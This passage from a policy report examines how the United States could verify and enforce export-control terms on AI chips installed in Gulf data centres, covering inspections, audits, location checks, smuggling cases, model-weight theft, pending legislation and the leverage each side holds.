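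The last row shows a large gap in the limits. Chips that stay in the United States are never exported, and Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. A Chinese developer that loses its contract in Abu Dhabi could look for one in Texas, where it would compete with American companies for power.

BIS justified the rental limit by arguing that Chinese companies could use this much computing power to build models that help with weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. The same argument applies to 500,000 H200s in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says that the H200 sales increase China's supply of high-end chips and its ability to develop better frontier models. It also calls cloud rental an easy way around the controls on shipments.

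The two policies are easier to reconcile for Nvidia's newest chips. A GB300 has a TPP of about 39,600, well above the 21,000 limit for case-by-case sales to China, so renting abroad was the main legal way for a Chinese company to use one. The January rule also lets BIS count each shipment and protect American customers from shortages, which it could not do with an unregulated rental market in Malaysia. If BIS had applied the rental limit only to chips that it would refuse to sell to China, the policy would be fairly consistent.

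But the limit also covers H200s, and it is hard to defend as a way to control how those chips are used. A data centre in Abu Dhabi can close a Chinese customer's account the same day if American officials object. Once the same chips are in Shanghai, the United States can refuse to send more, but it has no practical way to stop anyone from using them.

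## What the United States can check and stop once the chips are installed

To keep control of AI chips already running in Abu Dhabi, American officials have to detect violations of the terms and then stop them without consequences the United States is unwilling to accept. Both tasks are harder than refusing a shipment.

### Inspectors on the ground

BIS posts export control officers abroad, including in the UAE. They carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that controlled goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. The officers in the UAE also help monitor trade in every other kind of sensitive American good, according to the Federal Register, so AI chips are a small part of their job.

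BIS had only about a dozen of these officers worldwide in 2024. In fiscal year 2023 it made a record of just over 1,500 end-use checks, covering every kind of controlled good. If a dozen officers had made all the checks, each would have averaged one every two working days. Agents who fly in from the United States share the work, but this pace still leaves little time for a site with tens of thousands of chips. Congress has since raised the agency's yearly budget from $191 million to about $235 million, which would buy about 8,000 GB300s at the price Reuters reported.

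An officer who gets inside can establish quite a lot about the hardware. The 35,000 GB300s that Commerce approved for G42 would fill 486 racks, and two people could count those in a day. Checking that every rack still holds its chips takes longer, so an inspector would probably open a sample. Suppose that someone has emptied five of the 486 racks and the inspector opens 60 at random. The chance of finding at least one empty rack is:

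1 − (1 − 60/486)⁵ ≈ 48%

Opening 200 racks raises the chance to 93%. These figures assume the operator has no time to prepare. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections must come at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections do, because an operator with a warning can move things before the inspectors arrive. Neither BIS nor the UAE has announced how much notice an American inspector must give in Abu Dhabi, or whether one may enter uninvited.

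As the CSIS visitors found in 2024, a tour also gives little idea of who is using the machines. For that, officials need records.

### Audits and customer records

Microsoft and G42 set up a joint compliance committee under their 2024 agreement. Chavez reports that it is meant to meet every quarter to review risks and check that both companies are keeping their promises. By the earlier estimate, 50,000 H100s need about two months to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a customer could train a very large model in the three months between meetings.

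The committee also covers only part of G42. Chavez concludes that the agreement and the 2024 export licence appear to cover the systems Microsoft operates inside G42's buildings, but not G42's other AI projects. He found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE in October 2025. The third-party checks Ambassador Al Otaiba promised may fill this gap, but nobody has published results from any.

A competent auditor can find administrators without background checks, contracts without ownership papers, and accounts that used more chips than they paid for. But the auditor relies on records supplied by the operator, and may see nothing wrong if the operator's staff have kept a second set or a customer lied when it signed.

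Know-your-customer checks have a similar limit. G42 and its affiliates compare the companies they deal with against the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several lists of restricted parties. A sanctioned company that applies under its own name will fail this check, but a new shell company will probably pass.

Customer records are therefore more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. If American intelligence learns that a particular Dubai company is Chinese-owned, G42's billing records can show within hours how many chips it rented and when. The CIA officer Jonny Gannon did roughly this when he compared Peng Xiao's promises with intelligence from elsewhere. No other check shows whether an operator has crossed the November limit on Chinese customers, so enforcing that limit depends on honestly kept records or a good informant.

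### Locating chips from a distance

NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 chips, a fifth of the number that the draft agreement of May 2025 would have let into the UAE each year. NVIDIA also visits customers' sites after delivery.

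A common way to locate a chip is to time its replies. A trusted server in a known place sends a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most 100 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 6,000 km from Abu Dhabi, would need at least 60 milliseconds to reply to a server there. Congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the chip can't seem closer because the signal can't travel faster.

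This method is good for detecting that a chip has left the country, but much less precise within a city. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Someone could move a chip to the building next door without being noticed. Location checks also don't show who is renting the chip, and a well-equipped adversary might still make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

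The signed reports that Fleet Intelligence relies on also work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which excludes the A100s, H100s and H200s that Microsoft installed in the UAE under its first licences. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a customer that refuses. The requirement applies to non-US providers, so G42 might escape it by becoming an American company, which BIS wants it to do by April 2027.

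It is also hard to tell whether a chip that stops responding is missing or merely broken. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faults in chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. If every such fault permanently disabled a chip, which is surely too pessimistic, about 9% would fail each year. At that rate, as many as 3,200 of G42's 35,000 chips would fail each year, and someone would have to account for each one.

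### Known cases of diversion

Nobody now disputes that American accelerators reach China illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had followed the rules.

Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China vary widely. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a Center for a New American Security paper, puts the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. It also notes that BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. SemiAnalysis's later estimate of more than 1.5 GW implies a much larger total by late 2026.

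The main criminal cases are smaller, with one exception:

| Where and when prosecutors announced the case | Alleged scale | Result at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million | Three men charged with fraud |
| Florida, November 2025 | About 400 A100s delivered, later shipments stopped | Four people charged |
| Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | One company and its owner had pleaded guilty; agents had seized more than $50 million of chips and cash |
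| New York, March 2026 | About $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia, many of them allegedly bound for China | Three people charged, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro |

If the chips cost about $30,000 each, the Texas case involved some 5,000 of them, less than 4% of the central estimate for 2024 alone. Prosecutors catch only part of the trade, usually months after the chips have gone.

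The Megaspeed affair raises a different worry about how well a seller checks its own customers. Senators from both parties questioned Huang about Nvidia's sales to the Singapore company and his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer position, which will report to both Huang and the board.

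There is less public evidence from the Gulf. Reuters' source said in 2025 that smugglers were moving chips through the UAE, but no published prosecution appears to involve accelerators from a licensed Emirati or Saudi data centre. The absence of such cases is only mildly reassuring, because few of these chips had reached the Gulf before 2026, and the US government, having just rewarded an ally, has little reason to look hard for embarrassing cases.

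### Stealing a model while the chips stay put

None of these checks would detect someone copying a file of model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. The Diffusion Rule's limit on outgoing data would have slowed this down. At one megabit per second, for example, the same copy would take about 93 days, which would give guards a fair chance of noticing it.

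Such a strict limit suits a training site, which has little reason to send much data out, but not a site that serves customers. If a million people are reading answers at once and each receives 200 bytes of text a second, the site must send out 1.6 gigabits a second, and at that speed a terabyte takes less than an hour and a half. Stargate UAE is supposed to serve customers across half the world, so its operators would have to watch where data goes as well as how much leaves.

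Encryption has improved since Brad Smith called it promising in 2024. Nvidia's newer chips can keep weights encrypted until they reach the processor, so an administrator who copies them gets nothing useful. But in October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat protections in Intel and AMD processors that Nvidia's scheme partly relies on. The host's technicians have physical access even on a campus where Americans hold all the passwords.

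RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts defences into five levels, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. RAND judged that AI companies could not yet reach that level and would need government help to do so.

A theft of model weights could remain secret for a long time, and nobody can recall a copied file. The government also has less say over this risk than it had planned, because BIS repealed its unenforced controls on weights in November 2026. American developers can now decide which models to keep in Abu Dhabi. The simplest precaution is to serve last year's model from the Gulf and keep the newest in the United States. This would limit the damage from a theft, but it would displease Emirati customers who were promised the best models.

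### Three bills in the defence package

Congress may soon make some of these checks compulsory. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites Politico's report that he had not signalled support for them before. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills' supporters needed.

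| Bill | What it would do | Effect on Gulf campuses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restrict Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres | Mainly through the limits on Chinese customers |
| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad | Direct |
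| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, with 150 days for partner countries to align their rules | Indirect, by slowing Huawei |

The bills were not yet law on 4 December, and the final text of the defence bill was still unpublished. The House passed its version in July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), and Senator Jim Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate version that month (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so their prospects are good. But Congress left a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the 2025 bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing.

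For a campus in Abu Dhabi, the Chip Security Act matters most. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips, according to Rehman, who quotes the text but has no legal training. Commerce could choose the mechanism, such as on-site audits or location checks. If Congress enacts that text in December, the deadline will fall eight months after G42's approval is due to expire. The requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers of chips, so it probably would not cover chips already installed.

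The power to block licences would not let Congress stop sales to the UAE buyers that BIS approved in July, because those buyers need no licences. One expert told Hancock that Congress has limited direct power over such sales in general, because the executive branch decides on licences.

The wording on Chinese customers could be more useful. BIS's authority over rentals is open to dispute, and an operator facing a penalty might challenge the November rule in court. A statute, which Nvidia says it supports, would remove most of the basis for that challenge.

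### How to stop a running campus

Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches. American officials therefore have to act through people who supply the campus, run it or handle its money.

| Measure | When the campus would feel it | Main cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke G42's approval | New imports stop at once; running chips carry on | Anger in Abu Dhabi |
| Withhold new chips from the whole country | At the next planned expansion, usually within months | Lost sales and delays for American companies there |
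| Withhold spare parts and software | Gradually, over a year or two | Less secure systems, including some that Americans use |
| Order American operators to leave | Within hours or days | American companies lose their own computing power |
| Sanction G42 | Within days, through banks and suppliers | Frozen partnerships, lost investment, less military cooperation |

General Prohibition Ten, a provision of export law, is a stronger tool than revocation. It bars anyone from using or servicing an item if they know that an export violation has occurred in connection with it. If BIS told Oracle that someone had broken the rules with a particular set of racks, Oracle would have to stop working on them or risk prosecution in the United States. G42's own engineers might keep working on them. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, or about $2 billion for 35,000 GB300s, but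 to collect the fine it would have to find assets it could reach.

Withholding spare parts would work slowly. Even at Meta's fault rate, taken here as an upper limit, a campus that could not replace anything would still have about 83% of its chips after two years (0.91 × 0.91). Technicians could also take working parts from broken servers. Withholding software updates would be slow too, because the machines would continue to run their current software, though they would miss security fixes and may eventually be unable to run new models.

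An order to American operators would work far faster. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara immediately lost access to its email and documents. It sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored service about a week after the cut-off. Emirati ministries that depend on Azure or Oracle would lose service just as quickly, and would presumably ask a court or a minister to reverse the decision.

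Treasury sanctions on G42 would normally also apply to any company that G42 owns by half or more. If G42 still held its 60% of Khazna, Microsoft could not pay Khazna rent on its Emirati data centres without special permission. The Treasury could grant this, but each exception would weaken the sanctions. Some of G42's American shareholders would also be unable to sell their shares easily.

### The obsolescing bargain

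In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about American multinationals, the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described a similar problem, which he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a mining company invests, the host country needs its money and skill and offers generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move it. By then the host has learned how the business works, the risk of failure has passed, and local politicians start to ask why foreigners keep so much of the profit. The government then raises taxes, demands shares or takes over the mine.

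Abu Dhabi, as host, has changed its terms with foreign companies before. In 1973, it took a 25% share of their main oil concessions, and a year later it raised that share to 60%.

AI campuses resemble mines in that part of the investment cannot be moved. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the cost goes on buildings, land and utility works. An American developer that comes to depend on Abu Dhabi to serve its customers in Asia and Africa cannot quickly find another gigawatt. Emirati investment in the United States strengthens the host's position further. MGX helped to fund Stargate, and a company with an Emirati investor will hesitate to ask Washington to be strict. But that investment also gives Washington leverage, because the US government can freeze a stake in a Texas data centre much more easily than it can recover a rack from Abu Dhabi.

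A copper mine produces the same metal under a new owner, but a campus eventually needs new chips. The rest of its cost goes on servers and networks that companies usually write off in five or six years, and the best chips still come from American companies. Even before then, a host stuck with older chips would get much less computing from the same power plant, since a gigawatt of GB300s does roughly 40 to 50% more arithmetic than a gigawatt of H100s.

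Later research supports this exception. *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (Kobrin, 1987) found little evidence that foreign manufacturers inevitably lost bargaining power after investing, particularly where technology kept changing.

It also matters who owns the chips. Vernon's account applies fairly directly where Microsoft owns them, because an American company has sunk its capital abroad. G42, the Emirati company, has paid for everything in its own data halls, and its investment loses value if American supplies stop. The United States has no money at risk in those halls, but it also has no people inside them.

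The UAE's ambitions will make the chips of 2029 very valuable to it. Its strategists told CSIS that they want AI to provide 20% of non-oil GDP by 2031, and a foreign official told CSIS that Sheikh Tahnoon expects AI to be able to do any human job before long. The United States has already lost some leverage over what G42 does with its present chips, but it should keep its leverage over G42's growth as long as nobody else can supply comparable chips in quantity.

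### Lock-in and the Chinese alternative

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, 2025) separates three things that a government might want to control: where data centres stand, which country's companies run them, and which country's companies supply the chips. The UAE has data centres on its territory and, through G42, some control over running them, but its companies don't supply the chips. Chavez describes the Gulf arrangements as a hybrid of local ownership with American technology and influence over operations.

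G42 has tried to depend less on Nvidia by turning to Cerebras and AMD. This protects it if Nvidia raises prices or runs short, but not against BIS export restrictions, because all three companies are American.

Relying on Microsoft's cloud makes it expensive for Emirati customers to leave, but it does not stop them from adding a Chinese supplier. Microsoft's executives expected their cloud to lock the Emiratis in, and engineers who have written years of software for Azure and Nvidia's programming tools would need many months to move it. But the state telecoms company e& has worked with both American and Chinese partners. It launched a mobile computing platform with Huawei in March 2022, a few months after launching a similar one with Microsoft. In October 2024, eight months after its memorandum with Huawei, it announced a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon.

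It is unclear whether G42 has promised to stay away from Huawei. Chavez treats the removal of Huawei's equipment as a voluntary step beyond the Microsoft agreement, but The New York Times reported that the agreement banned Huawei telecoms equipment. BIS has warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips may break US export rules, so a return to Huawei could bring penalties.

Huawei's main problem is quantity. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. That chip has a TPP of roughly 12,500, so the whole year's output would match:

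600,000 × 12,500 ÷ 39,600 ≈ 190,000 GB300s

Those GB300s would need 0.5 to 0.6 GW, a little over a tenth of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. Chinese companies want the same chips, and Beijing is unlikely to send many abroad while its own developers are short of them. Chris McGuire estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce only about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

The Gulf might suit Huawei better than most places because it has spare power to run less efficient systems. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a large Huawei system used 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's equivalent. But Huawei could not have replaced American supply of frontier compute in 2026. How soon it could do so depends partly on whether Congress passes the MATCH Act and whether the Netherlands and Japan go along with it.

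### A breach on a large campus

Suppose 3 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus is running in a few years. American companies own and operate 2.4 GW, and an Emirati company has the other 0.6 GW, the same split as in the May 2025 draft. One American developer has a fifth of its computing power there. American intelligence then discovers that the Emirati company has been renting 20,000 GB300s, about 66 times the legal threshold, to a Chinese developer without a licence.

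Washington could respond narrowly, by stopping shipments of new chips and parts to the Emirati company, or broadly, by ordering every American company off the campus. The table takes construction costs from Epoch AI and the chip price from Reuters. For annual revenue per gigawatt, it uses the range discussed earlier, from $10 billion to SemiAnalysis's figure of $100 billion. It assumes the Emirati company had expected 100,000 new chips a year.

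| Response | Who loses | First month | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop supplies to the Emirati company | United States | Almost nothing | Up to $6 billion of chip sales, less whatever other buyers take |
| | UAE | About 8,000 expected chips | About 200,000 expected chips, and up to 17% of those already running |
| Order all American companies out | United States | $2–20 billion of sales | Up to $91 billion to build the same capacity elsewhere, plus sales lost in the meantime |
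| | UAE | American cloud services, rent and $90–180 million of electricity sales | $2–4 billion of electricity sales, all new American chips and most of the tenants |

The broad response is expensive, but a worse problem is that ordering the operators out before the racks are removed might leave frontier compute in the hands of a host that had just broken its word. The American halls would hold between 700,000 and 960,000 GB300s. Operators could delete their models and cancel every password before they left, but removing the racks would take months, and the trucks would need Emirati permission to reach the airport.

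So American officials would almost certainly choose the narrow response, and the UAE would know that. In the first month, the Emirati company would hardly suffer, because its running chips would still earn money. But it would presumably have to drop the Chinese customer to have any hope of getting more chips. Over two years, the pressure would become severe, because the company would miss a generation or two of chips while its rivals in Riyadh bought them.

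The threat works only if officials maintain it. During those two years, the American developer would be asking Washington to avoid a quarrel with the people who control a fifth of its power supply. American forces might need Al Dhafra Air Base again, and the UAE could offer to invest more. Under the Diffusion Rule, which limited a developer to placing 7% of its computing power in any one capped country, a developer that lost the whole campus would have lost at most 7% of its computing power instead of 20%.

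The two governments would probably settle within a few months. The Emirati company might close the account, dismiss a few managers, pay a fine and accept an American auditor with access to its billing records. In return, BIS would let deliveries resume, but the Chinese developer would keep whatever model it had trained.
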